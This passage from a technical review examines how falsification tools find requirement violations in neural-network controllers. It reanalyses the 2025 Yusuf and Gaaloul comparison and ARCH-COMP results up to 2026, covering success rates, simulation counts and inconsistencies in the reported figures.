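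A fast program saves time only where the network takes up much of the simulation time, which is doubtful for some of the Simulink systems in this field. Something other than network size evidently determined the time in Xie and colleagues' measurements, since fuel control with a network of 45 hidden neurons took 156 seconds per simulation, while cruise control with 150 took 28.

### Changing the surroundings

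A self-driving car responds to sensor readings, which a falsifier cannot choose freely because they depend on where the car is. In *Falsification of Autonomous Systems in Rich Environments*, Elimelech, Lahijanian and colleagues (2024) therefore vary the car's surroundings and let the simulator produce the readings. They call this method meta-planning because it treats the search as a route-planning problem.

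1. Start with an environment and the car's simulated path through it. Together, these form one "meta-state".
2. Make a local change to the environment, such as moving an obstacle.
3. Recompute only the part of the path that the change affects, which gives a new meta-state.
4. Continue until the search reaches a meta-state in which the path violates the requirement.

A standard motion-planning algorithm, such as the rapidly exploring random tree (RRT), selects which meta-state to change next. The method needs no robustness value, but it can use any available knowledge about the system. It treats the controller as a black box, so here too neural networks motivate the method, but it does not use their internal structure.

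Elimelech and colleagues tested meta-planning on a single system of their own, an obstacle-avoiding car with a neural controller, where it outperformed the alternatives. They had a good reason not to use the usual test systems, such as cruise control and fuel control. They point out that the inputs to those systems are simple signals that can vary freely, so the systems cannot show the benefit of changing an environment. But using their own system means that their results cannot be compared with those of FalsifAI, Mosaic or Synthify.

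### Which tools have met

The table lists the test systems and opponents behind each method's main results.

| Method | Test systems with neural controllers | Baselines | Attempts or limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient search | Steam condenser; small two-variable system (no baseline) | Random sampling and annealing from S-TaLiRo | 50 runs of up to 60 s |
| FalsifAI | Cruise control, fuel control, DC converter | Breach, S-TaLiRo, input-coverage variant | 30 attempts |
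| Mosaic | Cruise control, fuel control, chemical reactor | Random sampling, Breach, variant without the model | 30 attempts, after 20,000 simulations to build the model |
| Synthify | Eight public control systems | Ψ-TaLiRo | Equal numbers of trials; equal time |
| Meta-planning | Obstacle-avoiding car | Other ways of searching the same environments | Simulation effort until a violation |

The next table shows which of these experiments and those of Song and colleagues compared each pair of tools. A dash means that none did.

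| | Breach | S-TaLiRo or Ψ-TaLiRo | Gradient search | FalsifAI | Mosaic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S-TaLiRo | Song and colleagues' nine systems, 300 simulations each | | | | |
| Gradient search | – | Steam condenser, 60 s | | | |
| FalsifAI | Cruise control, fuel control, converter | Cruise control | – | | |
| Mosaic | Cruise control, fuel control, reactor | – | – | – | |
| Synthify | – | Eight systems, equal trials | – | – | – |

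Every comparison in the table includes a general-purpose tool, but none tests two of the new methods against each other. The new methods also cannot be compared indirectly through their results against the general-purpose tools. For example, FalsifAI and Mosaic both beat Breach on cruise control, but with different networks, so the size of each lead depends partly on how hard those networks are to falsify.

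Both groups published their code, so the two tools could be compared directly. The comparison would have to use the same trained networks and requirements for both tools, and count Mosaic's 20,000 preparatory simulations. It should also include the variants that search without neuron coverage or an abstract model, since these performed nearly as well as the full tools in the original experiments. Adding S-TaLiRo would take more work, because the FalsifAI repository lists scripts for FalsifAI and Breach but none for it.

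## Whether falsification works less well on neural controllers: the 2025 comparison

FalsifAI, Mosaic and similar tools are based on the premise that ordinary falsifiers are worse at finding faults in neural controllers than in traditional ones. Yusuf and Gaaloul tested this in 2025 by running an established falsifier, S-TaLiRo, on traditional and DRL versions of the same systems. S-TaLiRo found violations less often in the DRL versions, and they concluded that neural controllers need adapted verification methods. Another possible explanation for the result is that the DRL versions had fewer violations to find.

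### Comparing the diagrams

The study covers eight of Song and colleagues' nine systems, all except the water tank. Before running any falsifier, Yusuf and Gaaloul compared the Simulink diagrams of each system's two versions. They counted the blocks that carry out control logic, data processing or decisions, leaving out blocks such as displays and data-type conversions. They also counted every connection to or from a counted block.

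| System | Blocks, traditional | Blocks, DRL | Connections, traditional | Connections, DRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 142 | 211 | 334 | 475 |
| Fuel control | 154 | 191 | 295 | 407 |
| Lane keeping | 219 | 86 | 546 | 189 |
| Rocket landing | 76 | 107 | 170 | 243 |
| Steam condenser | 35 | 89 | 73 | 184 |
| Wind turbine | 88 | 159 | 203 | 343 |
| Parking | 89 | 173 | 247 | 411 |
| Chemical reactor | 129 | 116 | 326 | 244 |
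| Average | 116.5 | 141.5 | 274.25 | 312 |

The paper reports that the DRL versions have 25.7% more blocks and 20.5% more connections on average, but the averages in the last row give increases of only 21.5% and 13.8%. Dividing the difference between each system's two versions by their mean, then averaging the eight results, reproduces the published figures exactly, though the paper does not mention this formula. For the condenser, it gives (89 − 35) / 62, or 87%, although the number of blocks rose by 154%. Averaging the eight ordinary percentage changes would give an increase of 46.5%. All three methods show an average increase, but its size depends heavily on the formula.

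Yusuf and Gaaloul suggest that the extra blocks and connections make DRL systems harder to verify. But much of the increase may come from a template for connecting a network to a plant. In a 2026 follow-up, they found that all 23 DRL controllers in their larger collection used the same Simulink scaffold, whatever the plant. The 2025 counts are consistent with this. Counting all blocks, the DRL versions of fuel control, the condenser and the wind turbine have 124, 154 and 175 more blocks than the traditional ones, even though the traditional models range from 61 blocks to 302.

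Diagram size also does not explain the results for the chemical reactor. The DRL version has a smaller diagram than the traditional version, yet Song and colleagues' falsifiers found violations only in the traditional one. S-TaLiRo does not use the diagram in its search anyway.

### What S-TaLiRo found

For the falsification experiment, Yusuf and Gaaloul chose three systems with eight requirements from the ARCH competition.

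- Fuel control has three requirements, all of which limit the error in the air-to-fuel ratio.
- The wind turbine has four. They limit the blade angle, the generator torque, the rotor speed, and how long the blade angle may stay away from its demanded value.
- The steam condenser has one, the same pressure band of 87 to 87.5 as in the 2026 suite.

The neural versions used controllers trained with DDPG, a standard DRL algorithm. S-TaLiRo searched by simulated annealing, with 30 executions per requirement and at most 300 iterations per execution. Testing eight requirements in two versions each could therefore take up to 144,000 simulations. The comparison covered only three systems because of the computation required.

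On average, S-TaLiRo found a violation in 26.25 of 30 executions on the traditional versions and in 18.25 on the DRL versions. According to the text, it falsified seven of the eight requirements on the traditional versions and five on the DRL versions.

An average of 26.25 over eight requirements means 210 successful executions, which equals seven requirements at 30 executions each. If S-TaLiRo falsified only seven requirements, it falsified each of them in every execution. For the DRL versions, the total is 146 successes out of a possible 150 for five requirements, so only four executions failed on those five. In the separate results for the condenser, S-TaLiRo also failed in four of 30 executions on the DDPG controller. If both experiments used the same runs, it falsified the other four requirements every time.

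For at least two requirements, S-TaLiRo succeeded in all 30 executions on the traditional version and in none on the DRL version. These requirements therefore account for nearly all of the large gap between the averages, which does not come from a general decline in success. The paper gives only the averages, so it is unclear which requirements they were.

The inference also shows that the 2025 set-up differed from Song and colleagues'. For the turbine's blade-angle limit, Song and colleagues used the same formula, tool, algorithm and budget, and falsified the traditional version in 20 of 30 attempts. The 2025 averages are possible only with 30 or 0 successes. The input ranges or signal shapes may have differed.

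In a second experiment, Yusuf and Gaaloul compared the condenser's PID controller with four DRL controllers.

| Condenser controller | Executions with a violation | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| PID | 30 of 30 | 0.2 s |
| A2C | 29 of 30 | 70.2 s |
| DDPG | 26 of 30 | 59.4 s |
| TD3 | 25 of 30 | 80.4 s |
| PPO | 24 of 30 | 85.6 s |

The paper's table of these results also has a column for the number of requirements falsified across all models. It lists eight of eight for the traditional versions and six of eight for each DRL algorithm, which contradicts the seven and five in the text. The text's numbers are probably right, because they closely fit the averages. It is also unclear where the numbers for A2C, TD3 and PPO come from, since the text describes tests of those three only on the condenser, which has a single requirement.

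Yusuf and Gaaloul conclude from the condenser results that S-TaLiRo's effectiveness varies with the DRL algorithm. The evidence for this is weak. If S-TaLiRo were equally likely to succeed on the A2C and PPO controllers, a gap as large as 29 to 24 would occur about one time in ten. The comparison also includes only one network per algorithm, so a difference could come from the individual network rather than the algorithm.

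### A weaker search or a safer system

The study changes the controller and keeps the plant, requirements, tool and budget the same. Yusuf and Gaaloul cite this design as a strength, and it rules out many other explanations. But a new controller can change both how many inputs violate the requirement and how hard those inputs are to find, and a falsification rate doesn't separate these two effects.

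Random search shows how large the first effect can be. Suppose a share p of all permitted inputs violates the requirement. One random simulation misses with probability 1 − p, and 300 independent simulations all miss with probability (1 − p)^300. The chance of at least one success is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^300

| Share of inputs that violate the requirement | Chance of success in 300 simulations | Simulations needed for a 95% chance |
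|---|---|---|
| 10% | Nearly 100% | About 30 |
| 1% | 95% | About 300 |
| 0.5% | 78% | About 600 |
| 0.1% | 26% | About 3,000 |
| 0.01% | 3% | About 30,000 |

Suppose 1% of inputs violate the requirement with a traditional controller and 0.1% with its neural replacement. With the same search method, the success rate drops from 95% to 26%, even though the neural controller is ten times safer by this measure. Someone who looked only at the success rates could mistake the improvement in the controller for a failure of the tool.

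The condenser results would fit this explanation. Random search would reach the observed rates of 24 to 29 out of 30 if between 0.5% and 1.1% of inputs violated the requirement, so even an unguided search could produce such rates when violations are fairly rare. These percentages are not estimates of the true shares, because S-TaLiRo used annealing. The study has no results for random search, so we can't tell how much the guidance helped on either version.

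The results are harder to interpret for the requirements that went from 30 successes to none. For each one, S-TaLiRo ran up to 9,000 simulations of the DRL version over 30 executions without finding a violation. The controller may never violate these requirements, or it may violate them in ways that annealing cannot find.

Part of Yusuf and Gaaloul's conclusion holds under either explanation. If violations are rarer, engineers need more simulations or a better search to find them, and 300 simulations may be too few. But it does not follow that the neural controller is less reliable, or that its neural structure causes the tool to fail.

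### Seconds and simulations

The contrast between 0.2 seconds and an average of 73.9 seconds over the four DRL controllers is the most striking result in the study. Search time is the number of simulations multiplied by the time per simulation, plus the time the tool takes to choose inputs, but the paper reports only the total.

The number of simulations cannot fully explain the difference in search time. The search on the PID version took 0.2 seconds and included at least one simulation, so a simulation of that version takes at most 0.2 seconds. At that speed, the full budget of 300 simulations would take at most 60 seconds. Searches on three of the four DRL controllers took longer than that on average, so each step of those searches must have been slower than with the PID version.

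Neural controllers can also be faster to simulate than traditional ones. In Song and colleagues' lane-keeping tests with annealing, one simulation took nearly nine seconds with the traditional controller, which solves an optimisation problem at each step, and about one second with the neural ones. Comparing falsification times in seconds would therefore make the neural controllers look easier to falsify simply because their simulations run faster.

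### One condenser, three kinds of controller

Researchers have tested the steam condenser with a PID controller, several DRL controllers and a recurrent network. All the tests check the pressure between 30 and 35 seconds.

| Controller | Experiment | Requirement | Attempts that found a violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| PID | Song and colleagues | Error at most 0.5 | 120 of 120, each on the first simulation |
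| PID | Yusuf and Gaaloul | Pressure from 87 to 87.5 | 30 of 30 |
| Three DRL controllers | Song and colleagues | Error at most 0.5 | 0 of 360 |
| Four DRL controllers | Yusuf and Gaaloul | Pressure from 87 to 87.5 | 104 of 120 |
| Recurrent network | Yaghoubi and Fainekos | Pressure from 87 to 87.5 | 0 of 100 without gradients, 100 of 100 with them |
| Recurrent network | Khandait and colleagues | Pressure from 87 to 87.5 | None by any tool that reported results |

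The set-ups in the table do not all match, so its apparent ranking of the controllers from easy to hard, with PID first and the recurrent network last, may be misleading. If the target pressure is in the middle of the band, Song and colleagues' requirement allows an error of 0.5, while Yusuf and Gaaloul's allows only 0.25. A DRL controller whose error sometimes reaches 0.3 would then always meet the first requirement but sometimes violate the second. This could explain why Song and colleagues found no violations in DRL controllers, while Yusuf and Gaaloul found them in most executions.

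The inputs may differ too. The competition lets the steam flow vary between 3.99 and 4.01, as Yaghoubi and Fainekos did, but the other two papers don't list their ranges. The DRL controllers may also be different networks, since Yusuf and Gaaloul tested one trained with TD3 and Song and colleagues' condenser experiments included none trained that way.

Each kind of controller still has something to show about the two explanations.

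The PID controller is unsafe under both requirements. In Song and colleagues' tests, S-TaLiRo needed only one simulation, which took 0.2 seconds. Yusuf and Gaaloul's average was also 0.2 seconds, so their searches probably ended on the first simulation too. The traditional controller's results in the 2025 condenser comparison therefore reflect its bad tuning rather than how well the search works.

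The DRL controllers violate the tighter requirement, but not on most inputs. If they did, S-TaLiRo would have needed far fewer simulations to find a violation. They are probably safer than the PID controller under the same requirement. It is unknown how many violations S-TaLiRo should have found.

In at least one experiment on the recurrent network, random sampling and annealing found no violations, but Yaghoubi and Fainekos found some using gradients. This is the clearest case of a black-box falsifier missing faults in a neural controller. The competition's results are probably another such case in the variant where teams choose the shape of the signal, because that variant permits the inputs that gradients found. This assumes that the organisers use the same network.

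The other variant divides the steam flow into 20 constant segments of 1.75 seconds each, and no one has shown that such a signal can violate the requirement. Khandait and colleagues also list an estimate from Part-X, an algorithm that divides the input space into regions and estimates what share of it violates a requirement. For these segmented inputs, the estimate's upper bound is 0.0027%. Even if the share were that large, random search with 1,500 simulations would succeed only 4% of the time. But the estimate may be unreliable, because for one of the gear requirements Part-X gave an upper bound of zero even though it had found violations in all ten runs.

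### The black-box objection

There is a good theoretical reason to doubt that the type of controller matters. If a PID controller and a neural network gave the same robustness for every input, a black-box falsifier would search both the same way.

High dimensionality and randomness do not readily explain why falsification would work less well on neural controllers, although Yusuf and Gaaloul write that traditional methods struggle with the "non-deterministic, high-dimensional behaviors" of AI-driven models. A network with thousands of weights does not add dimensions to the search. If each input signal has ten control points, the falsifier searches for ten numbers per signal whichever controller is in the loop. Randomness is not an obvious explanation either, because a controller trained with deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG) always gives the same command in the same state.

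The type of controller can affect falsification only by changing the robustness landscape, the function that assigns a robustness value to each input. Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues attribute the landscape's irregular shape to both the requirement and the simulated system. Both versions of a system have the same requirement, so any difference between their landscapes must come from their simulated behavior.

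That behavior can affect the search even when the share of violating inputs stays the same. Suppose two controllers each violate a requirement on 0.1% of inputs. On the first, robustness falls steadily towards the violations from far away, while on the second it is flat almost everywhere and drops suddenly at the edge of the violating region. Random search succeeds 26% of the time on both. A guided search would nearly always succeed on the first controller but do little better than random search on the second. It could do even worse on a third controller whose robustness has deep valleys that lead the search away from the violations.

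Neural networks could plausibly produce such landscapes. Yaghoubi and Fainekos note that small, carefully chosen changes to the input can make even well-trained networks give wrong outputs, which suggests narrow regions of bad behavior. In their condenser experiment, annealing reached lower robustness values than random sampling, so the guidance helped somewhat, but the values never fell below zero. Song and colleagues also suspected that neural controllers create more local minima.

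Traditional controllers also have rough landscapes. The fuel controller switches between modes, the transmission jumps between gears, and the traditional wind turbine uses a lookup table. A network with smooth activation functions might replace a sharp switch with a gradual change and make the search easier. None of the experiments so far has measured the landscapes of matched traditional and neural controllers.

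Neural controllers are not always hard to falsify, as the levitating magnet shows. In the 2026 competition, random sampling falsified its neural controller in all ten runs when the teams could choose the shape of the signal, after 39 simulations on average. On the variant with the wider tolerance, which used the same network and plant, random sampling did not falsify the controller in any of ten runs, with up to 1,500 simulations in each. This small change in tolerance made more difference than Yusuf and Gaaloul found between traditional and neural controllers.

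The objection is therefore right that a controller is not harder to falsify merely because it is a neural network. But the networks engineers train may still tend to have landscapes that mislead black-box searches, and experiments are needed to find out whether they do.

### An experiment that would decide

An experiment could use the existing models to distinguish between the two explanations by comparing controllers whose violations are equally common.

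1. Take the traditional and neural versions of one plant and fix the permitted inputs.
2. Simulate a large random sample of inputs on each version. With 100,000 simulations, a share of 0.1% can be estimated to within about 0.02 percentage points. At 0.2 seconds each, this takes less than six hours.
3. Adjust the limit in the requirement separately for each version until the same share of inputs violates it, such as 0.1%. Lidén Eddeland and colleagues tuned the constants in their Volvo formulas in a similar way.
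4. Run the falsifier on both versions many times with new random inputs, and count simulations instead of seconds.
5. Repeat the comparison with several plants and several separately trained networks for each.

With a share of 0.1% and a budget of 300, random search would succeed in about 26% of attempts on either version. If annealing succeeded in 90% of attempts on the traditional controllers and 40% on the neural ones, its guidance would clearly be less useful on neural controllers. If it succeeded in about 90% on both, the lower rates in earlier studies would probably reflect rarer violations.

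The third step can set different limits for the two versions, so the experiment would not show which controller is safer. The random samples from the second step would help to compare their safety under the original requirement. Changing the limit could also make the search easier or harder for reasons unrelated to the controller, which is one reason to repeat the test at several shares, such as 1%, 0.1% and 0.01%.

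The fifth step matters because 30 executions on one network show only how much results vary from the randomness of the search, not how much networks differ. The main comparison in the 2025 study used one DDPG controller for each of three plants, so its 240 executions on DRL versions tested only three networks.

When violations are too rare for random sampling, researchers can build a test system around a known violation, as some began to do in 2025. Any search that fails must then have missed a violation that exists. The recurrent condenser already partly serves this purpose, but a fair comparison would need a traditional counterpart with an equally rare violation.

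Adding random search as a baseline would be a smaller improvement to the 2025 study. S-TaLiRo already includes uniform random sampling, so this would require only more computing time. If random sampling showed the same drop between the traditional and DRL versions as annealing did, rarer violations would be the more likely explanation.

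## How the falsification competition compares tools, 2017 to 2026

The falsification category of ARCH-COMP publishes results for random search every year alongside those of the competing tools, whereas the 2025 comparison had none. All teams also work on the same models and requirements, so the competition comes closer than most studies to a direct comparison of general-purpose falsifiers. Eight tools took part in 2026. The organisers named no winner, and the detailed results support that decision.

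### Rules and how they changed

The competition calls the variant with free input shapes instance 1 and the one with prescribed shapes instance 2. In instance 1, a team's chosen shape must be "reasonable", meaning that it follows from the problem statement and does not use knowledge of the solution. The organisers judge this by common sense. Instance 2 requires, for example, that the magnet's reference position have exactly three constant segments. A fixed shape makes results easier to compare, but a possible drawback, according to the *ARCH-COMP 2021 Category Report*, is that optimisation-based tools are then compared only on their algorithms.

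Before 2021, the organisers collected only success statistics. Since then, teams have also submitted the inputs they found. A separate program checks whether each input is within the permitted range, whether it violates the requirement, and whether the reported robustness agrees with the verdict. The first round of checks uncovered configuration errors and numerical discrepancies.

The simulation limit has changed twice. In 2021, each tool had 50 runs per requirement, with at most 300 simulations per run. Ernst, Arcaini and colleagues (2022), in *ARCH-COMP 2022 Category Report*, removed the limit to better gauge how difficult each task was, and cut the number of runs to ten to save time. The ARIsTEO team still kept its limit of 300. In 2023, Menghi and colleagues introduced the present limit of 1,500 simulations per run. Ten runs therefore allow up to 15,000 simulations per requirement, the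 same total as in 2021. The longer runs give tools more chance to find rare violations, but the success rates are less precise because there are fewer runs.

The 2022 organisers also removed the wind turbine because every tool could falsify it in most runs and because they doubted that its wind input was a meaningful challenge. A year earlier, they had noticed that the model can take its wind from 13 preset histories instead of the falsifier's input, and they could not tell how the two interact. The preset histories might also explain Song and colleagues' contradictory turbine results, if their model included them.

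### The tools in 2026

- ARIsTEO fits a simple, fast model to recorded simulations and searches that model with S-TaLiRo. It checks each suspected violation on the real system and refits the fast model after a false alarm.
- ATheNA combines robustness with a second score that an engineer writes by hand for each requirement, and minimises the weighted average by simulated annealing.
- CRLFal trains a DRL agent to choose the input piece by piece. The reward reflects how much the system's current behavior contributes to a violation. It was new in 2026 and limited itself to 100 simulations per run.
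- FalCAuN rounds inputs and outputs to a few values, learns a finite-state machine that behaves like the system, and checks the requirement on that machine.
- FlexiFal trains a decision tree to predict robustness from the input and looks for inputs in the branches with the lowest predictions.
- ForeSee treats the requirement as a tree of smaller formulas and decides which of them to attack, then searches with CMA-ES.
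- GLLMPro, also new, asks a large language model to propose inputs.
- Ψ-TaLiRo is a toolbox with several search algorithms. Its team entered ConBO-LS, which uses a statistical model of robustness to choose the next input, and Part-X, which estimates how common violations are.

### Results in 2026

The table shows selected results that Khandait and colleagues report for instance 1. Each cell gives the number of successful runs out of ten, followed in parentheses by the mean number of simulations in those runs. A dash means no result. GLLMPro is missing because its team entered only instance 2.

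| Requirement | Random | ARIsTEO | ATheNA | CRLFal | FalCAuN | FlexiFal | ForeSee | ConBO-LS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transmission: engine speed (AT2) | 10 (7.6) | 10 (17.2) | 10 (179.2) | 10 (20.7) | 10 (128) | 10 (64) | 7 (52.4) | 10 (9.7) |
| Transmission: car speed (AT1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 (30.7) | 10 (448) | – | 8 (472.6) | 0 |
| Line of cars: last gap (CC4) | 0 | 0 | 2 (618) | 8 (43.6) | 10 (474), unconfirmed | – | 8 (522.8) | 0 |
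| Line of cars: all gaps (CCx) | 7 (338.1) | 6 (445.8) | 10 (268.8) | 10 (39.8) | 0 | 10 (1,100) | 10 (102.3) | 10 (232.2) |
| Magnet | 10 (38.6) | 3 (25) | 10 (198.3) | – | – | – | 10 (72.9) | 10 (366.9) |
| Magnet, wider tolerance | – | 0 | 0 | – | – | – | 9 (326.1) | 0 |
| Magnet, several parts | – | 0 | 0 | – | – | – | 0 | 0 |
| Steam condenser | – | 0 | 0 | – | 0 | – | 0 | 0 |

Many of the requirements are so easy to falsify that they don't distinguish good searches from bad ones. In this variant, random sampling succeeded in all ten runs on 12 of the 18 requirements for which it has results. On the engine-speed limit, it needed fewer simulations than any tool in the table, and ForeSee failed three times.

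The speed limit and the two requirements for the line of cars separate the tools better. CC4 is

always[0,65] eventually[0,30] always[0,5] (gap ≥ 8)

At every moment in the first 65 seconds, a five-second stretch in which the last two cars stay at least 8 apart must begin within the next 30 seconds. Random sampling never found a violation of this requirement, but ForeSee and CRLFal each did in eight runs. CCx requires all four gaps between neighboring cars to stay above 7.5 for 50 seconds.

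The results for neural controllers are sparse. CRLFal, which did well on the transmission and the cars, has none. Random sampling has results for only one of the four neural rows, so the tools can't be compared with chance on the other three. On the magnet's basic requirement, every tool that succeeded in all ten runs needed more simulations than random sampling did.

### A tool missing from the 2026 results

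At least one tool can falsify these neural controllers, despite the results in the last two rows. The *ARCH-COMP 2025 Category Report* (Khandait, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) shows that FReaK did so in all ten runs in 2025, but it did not take part in 2026.

FReaK treats the system as a black box. It fits a linear model with additional variables to recorded simulations, computes the states this model can reach, and solves an optimisation problem to find the reachable run with the lowest robustness. It then simulates the real system with the input that produces this run. If the simulated run does not violate the requirement, FReaK refits the model and tries again. It computes the reachable states with CORA, one of the tools from the AINNCS category.

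| Neural task, instance 1 | FReaK's successes in 2025 | Mean simulations |
|---|---|---|
| Magnet | 10 of 10 | 2 |
| Magnet, wider tolerance | 10 of 10 | 30.9 |
| Magnet, several parts | 10 of 10 | 192.3 |
| Steam condenser | 10 of 10 | 45.1 |

FReaK succeeded in every run on all 21 requirements for which it has results in this variant. With fixed input shapes, however, it failed in three of ten runs on CCx and has no result for the condenser.

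Breach had also falsified the condenser, in 48 of 50 runs in 2021. Its developers restricted the steam flow to pulses and searched only over the pulses' period and delay, which meant finding two numbers instead of the 20 levels that instance 2 normally requires. They reported this as an instance 2 result. If the pulses kept to the prescribed segments, fixed-shape inputs can violate the requirement too.

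These results show that black-box tools can find the violations without gradients or any knowledge of the network, if they model the system well or search a suitable family of inputs. In the earlier condenser experiments, by contrast, annealing and random sampling failed and gradient-based search succeeded. The 2026 failures are therefore evidence about the particular tools and their input shapes rather than about neural controllers in general.

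### What the averages hide

The competition reports the mean number of simulations over successful runs only. Suppose one tool finds a violation in two of ten runs, after 50 simulations on average, and another finds one in every run, after 400 on average. The first tool's reported mean is one-eighth of the second's, but its eight failed runs each used the full budget of 1,500 simulations. It therefore ran 8 × 1,500 + 2 × 50 = 12,100 simulations to find two violations, or 6,050 per violation, compared with 400 for the second tool.

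In general, if a share p of runs succeeds after m simulations on average, the cost per success is

m + 1,500 · (1 − p) / p

The 2026 results for CCx with fixed input shapes show how much this matters. The last column is calculated by assuming that failed runs used the whole budget.

| Approach | Successes | Mean over successful runs | Simulations per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| CRLFal | 10 | 39.8 | 40 |
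| ATheNA | 3 | 46.7 | 3,547 |
| ForeSee | 10 | 102.3 | 102 |
| ARIsTEO | 8 | 231.4 | 606 |
| ConBO-LS | 10 | 244.2 | 244 |
| Random sampling | 6 | 396.7 | 1,397 |
| FlexiFal | 10 | 1,100 | 1,100 |

By the published mean, ATheNA is second. By cost per success, it is last.

Not all teams follow the averaging rule. ConBO-LS has one success on CC4 in instance 2, with a mean of 1,387.3 simulations and a median of 1,500. The mean and median would be equal if they covered only the successful run, so the team apparently included the nine failed runs. If each of those used 1,500 simulations, the successful run took 373.

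With only ten runs, chance can also strongly affect the results. A tool that succeeds with probability p fails all ten runs with probability (1 − p)^10, which is 5% at p = 0.26. A result of 0 out of 10 is therefore compatible with a success probability of up to 26% (the 95% bound). With no successes in 50 runs, the number used in 2021, the bound would be 6%. ATheNA's two successes in ten runs on CC4 therefore do not show that it is better than random sampling, which had none. Even 10 successes against 6 could be chance, since two equally good tools would differ by that much about 9% of the time.

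For some tools, repeating the run adds no information. FalCAuN's mean and median are identical for every requirement it falsified, which suggests its ten runs were the same.

### Unequal conditions

The AINNCS tools all run on one server, but each falsification team uses its own machines and its own version of MATLAB. Counting simulations avoids most of the problems of comparing times on different computers, but it ignores the work a tool does between simulations. The 2023 report listed the share of time that each tool spent simulating. On the magnet in instance 1, random sampling spent 100% of its time simulating, while ARIsTEO spent only 1.5% and used nearly all the rest on its fast model. FReaK's low counts probably leave out similar work. The organisers have since stopped reporting this share but plan to bring it back once they have defined it properly.

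Results can also change without explanation. One transmission requirement limits the car's speed to 65 for 20 seconds if the engine stays below 3,000 revolutions per minute. In instance 1, ARIsTEO falsified it in all ten runs in 2025 and in none in 2026, although both reports describe the same model, requirement and settings. If the success probability had stayed the same, the chance of these results would be at most one in a million. The software, the machine or some unreported setting must have changed.

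Some tools also receive more human help than others. One requirement is that a car stay in first gear after shifting into it. For this, ATheNA's hand-written score rewards heavy braking and throttle values near 35%, 0% and 50% at the first three control points. Robustness has a weight of zero, so the search does not use the requirement itself and instead looks for a driving pattern that the engineers expect to break it. This is a realistic way to use the tool, since engineers in industry also know their systems, but the result measures the engineers' insight as well as the search.

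FlexiFal's team used trial and error to find the smallest training set and the fewest random simulations that still produced a violation. The published counts apparently leave out the simulations used to find these settings. The 2023 counts for NNFal, an earlier version, also left out the simulations that generated its training data, which is why the reported mean for one requirement could be only 1.22 simulations.

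ConBO-LS gets 1,500 simulations for all of a model's requirements together, while other tools get 1,500 for each requirement. In the transmission model, ten requirements share this budget. One simulation can test several requirements, which makes up for some of the difference, but ConBO-LS's failures on difficult requirements such as AT1 and CC4 are not directly comparable with those of other tools.

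Finally, CRLFal and FlexiFal support only instance 2, and their teams copied those results into the instance 1 table. This is legitimate in one sense, because instance 1 leaves the signal's shape free and so also allows the shape that instance 2 prescribes. But copying the results can badly distort the comparison, as the first-gear requirement shows.

| Input shape | Random | ARIsTEO | ATheNA | CRLFal | FlexiFal | ForeSee | ConBO-LS |
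|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free (instance 1) | 1 (923) | 0 | 5 (390.2) | 10 (40.7) | 10 (77.5) | 10 (34) | 0 |
| Fixed (instance 2) | 10 (20.5) | 10 (13.5) | 10 (85.9) | 10 (40.7) | 10 (77.5) | 10 (34) | 10 (10.1) |

CRLFal and FlexiFal seem far better than random sampling in the first row, but random sampling is faster than both in the second, where all tools use the same signal shape. This fixed shape forces abrupt changes in throttle and brake, which probably cause quick gear changes, whereas ConBO-LS uses smooth curves in instance 1. ForeSee's results are the same in both rows because it used piecewise constant signals throughout.

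### Checking the reported inputs

Independent checking catches some errors, but it can also reject valid inputs. In 2025 and 2026, the checking program rejected some of ARIsTEO's inputs for the fuel controller because the throttle angle was 61.2 degrees, while the rules require it to be below 61.2. The original values were just below the limit, but the file format, which restricts the number of digits to keep files small, rounded them up. A more precise format or a small tolerance in the checker would solve this.

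The underlying cause of FalCAuN's rejected results is that it evaluates requirements only at separate points in time, which are five seconds apart for the line of cars. Suppose the gap between the last two cars is at least 8 from second 11 to second 17 and smaller at all other times. The gap is then sufficient for more than five seconds, as CC4 demands. But of the points FalCAuN checks at seconds 10, 15 and 20, only second 15 has a sufficient gap. Because no two neighboring points meet the condition, FalCAuN reports a violation that does not exist in continuous time. The current version can account for the highest and lowest values between points, but not for formulas with nested operators, such as CC4, so FalCAuN's ten successes on that requirement are unconfirmed.

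The checker can also be wrong. In 2025 it rejected several of ARIsTEO's and ATheNA's inputs for the levitating magnet, but the organisers inspected them by hand and found them correct. The person who wrote the checker was no longer taking part, and nobody had time to find the bug. The 2025 tables list these results as confirmed, and the 2026 tables show a dash instead. The independent check therefore works worst on the magnet's controller, which is one of the two neural controllers.

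### Estimating how common violations are

Part-X estimates the share of inputs that cause violations, to help engineers judge how likely it is that violations remain after a failed search. It fits a statistical model of robustness in each region of the input space and keeps splitting the regions it cannot yet classify as violating or safe. It gives its estimate as a 95% confidence interval. The method assumes that robustness is continuous within small neighborhoods. Its budget is 2,000 simulations, more than the competition's limit.

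Random sampling can check these estimates, because the number of random simulations needed to find a violation depends on the same share of violating inputs. For AT2 with fixed input shapes, ten successful runs took 188 random simulations in total, so about 5.3% of inputs violate the requirement. With ten successes, such an estimate is accurate to within about a factor of two.

| Requirement, instance 2 | Share estimated from random sampling | Part-X interval |
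|---|---|---|
| Engine speed (AT2) | 5.3% | 11.6% to 27.7% |
| Staying in first gear (AT51) | 4.9% | 22.2% to 58.6% |
| Staying in second gear (AT52) | 1.3% | 0% to 0% |
| Distance between last two cars (CC1) | 6.1% | 28.3% to 88.6% |
| Magnet | 0.4% | 0% to 13.6% |

Only the magnet's interval contains the estimate from random sampling. Unless the two methods drew their inputs from different ranges, Part-X seems to overestimate the share of violating inputs in three cases and to miss it altogether in one, so its intervals should not be used as safety guarantees. For the condenser with free input shapes, Part-X gives an upper bound of zero, although FReaK falsified this variant in every run. The two results are compatible if the violating inputs occupy a tiny part of the space, but the bound does not prove that the system is safe.

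Khandait and colleagues decline to analyze the Part-X results in depth, but they encourage other teams to supply such estimates. That goal makes sense because a reliable estimate would make failed searches far more informative.

### No winner, but a shared baseline

The 2026 organisers conclude that no tool has "a definitive advantage over all the others" and that they cannot name a winner. They note that the tools work in completely different ways, that not every team could handle every requirement, and that some tools need time-consuming tuning for each task. They advise engineers to choose a tool that suits their needs. The 2025 report reached the same conclusion, despite FReaK's perfect record with free inputs. That was defensible given the gaps in FReaK's results and the unreported computing time, but the record deserved more attention.

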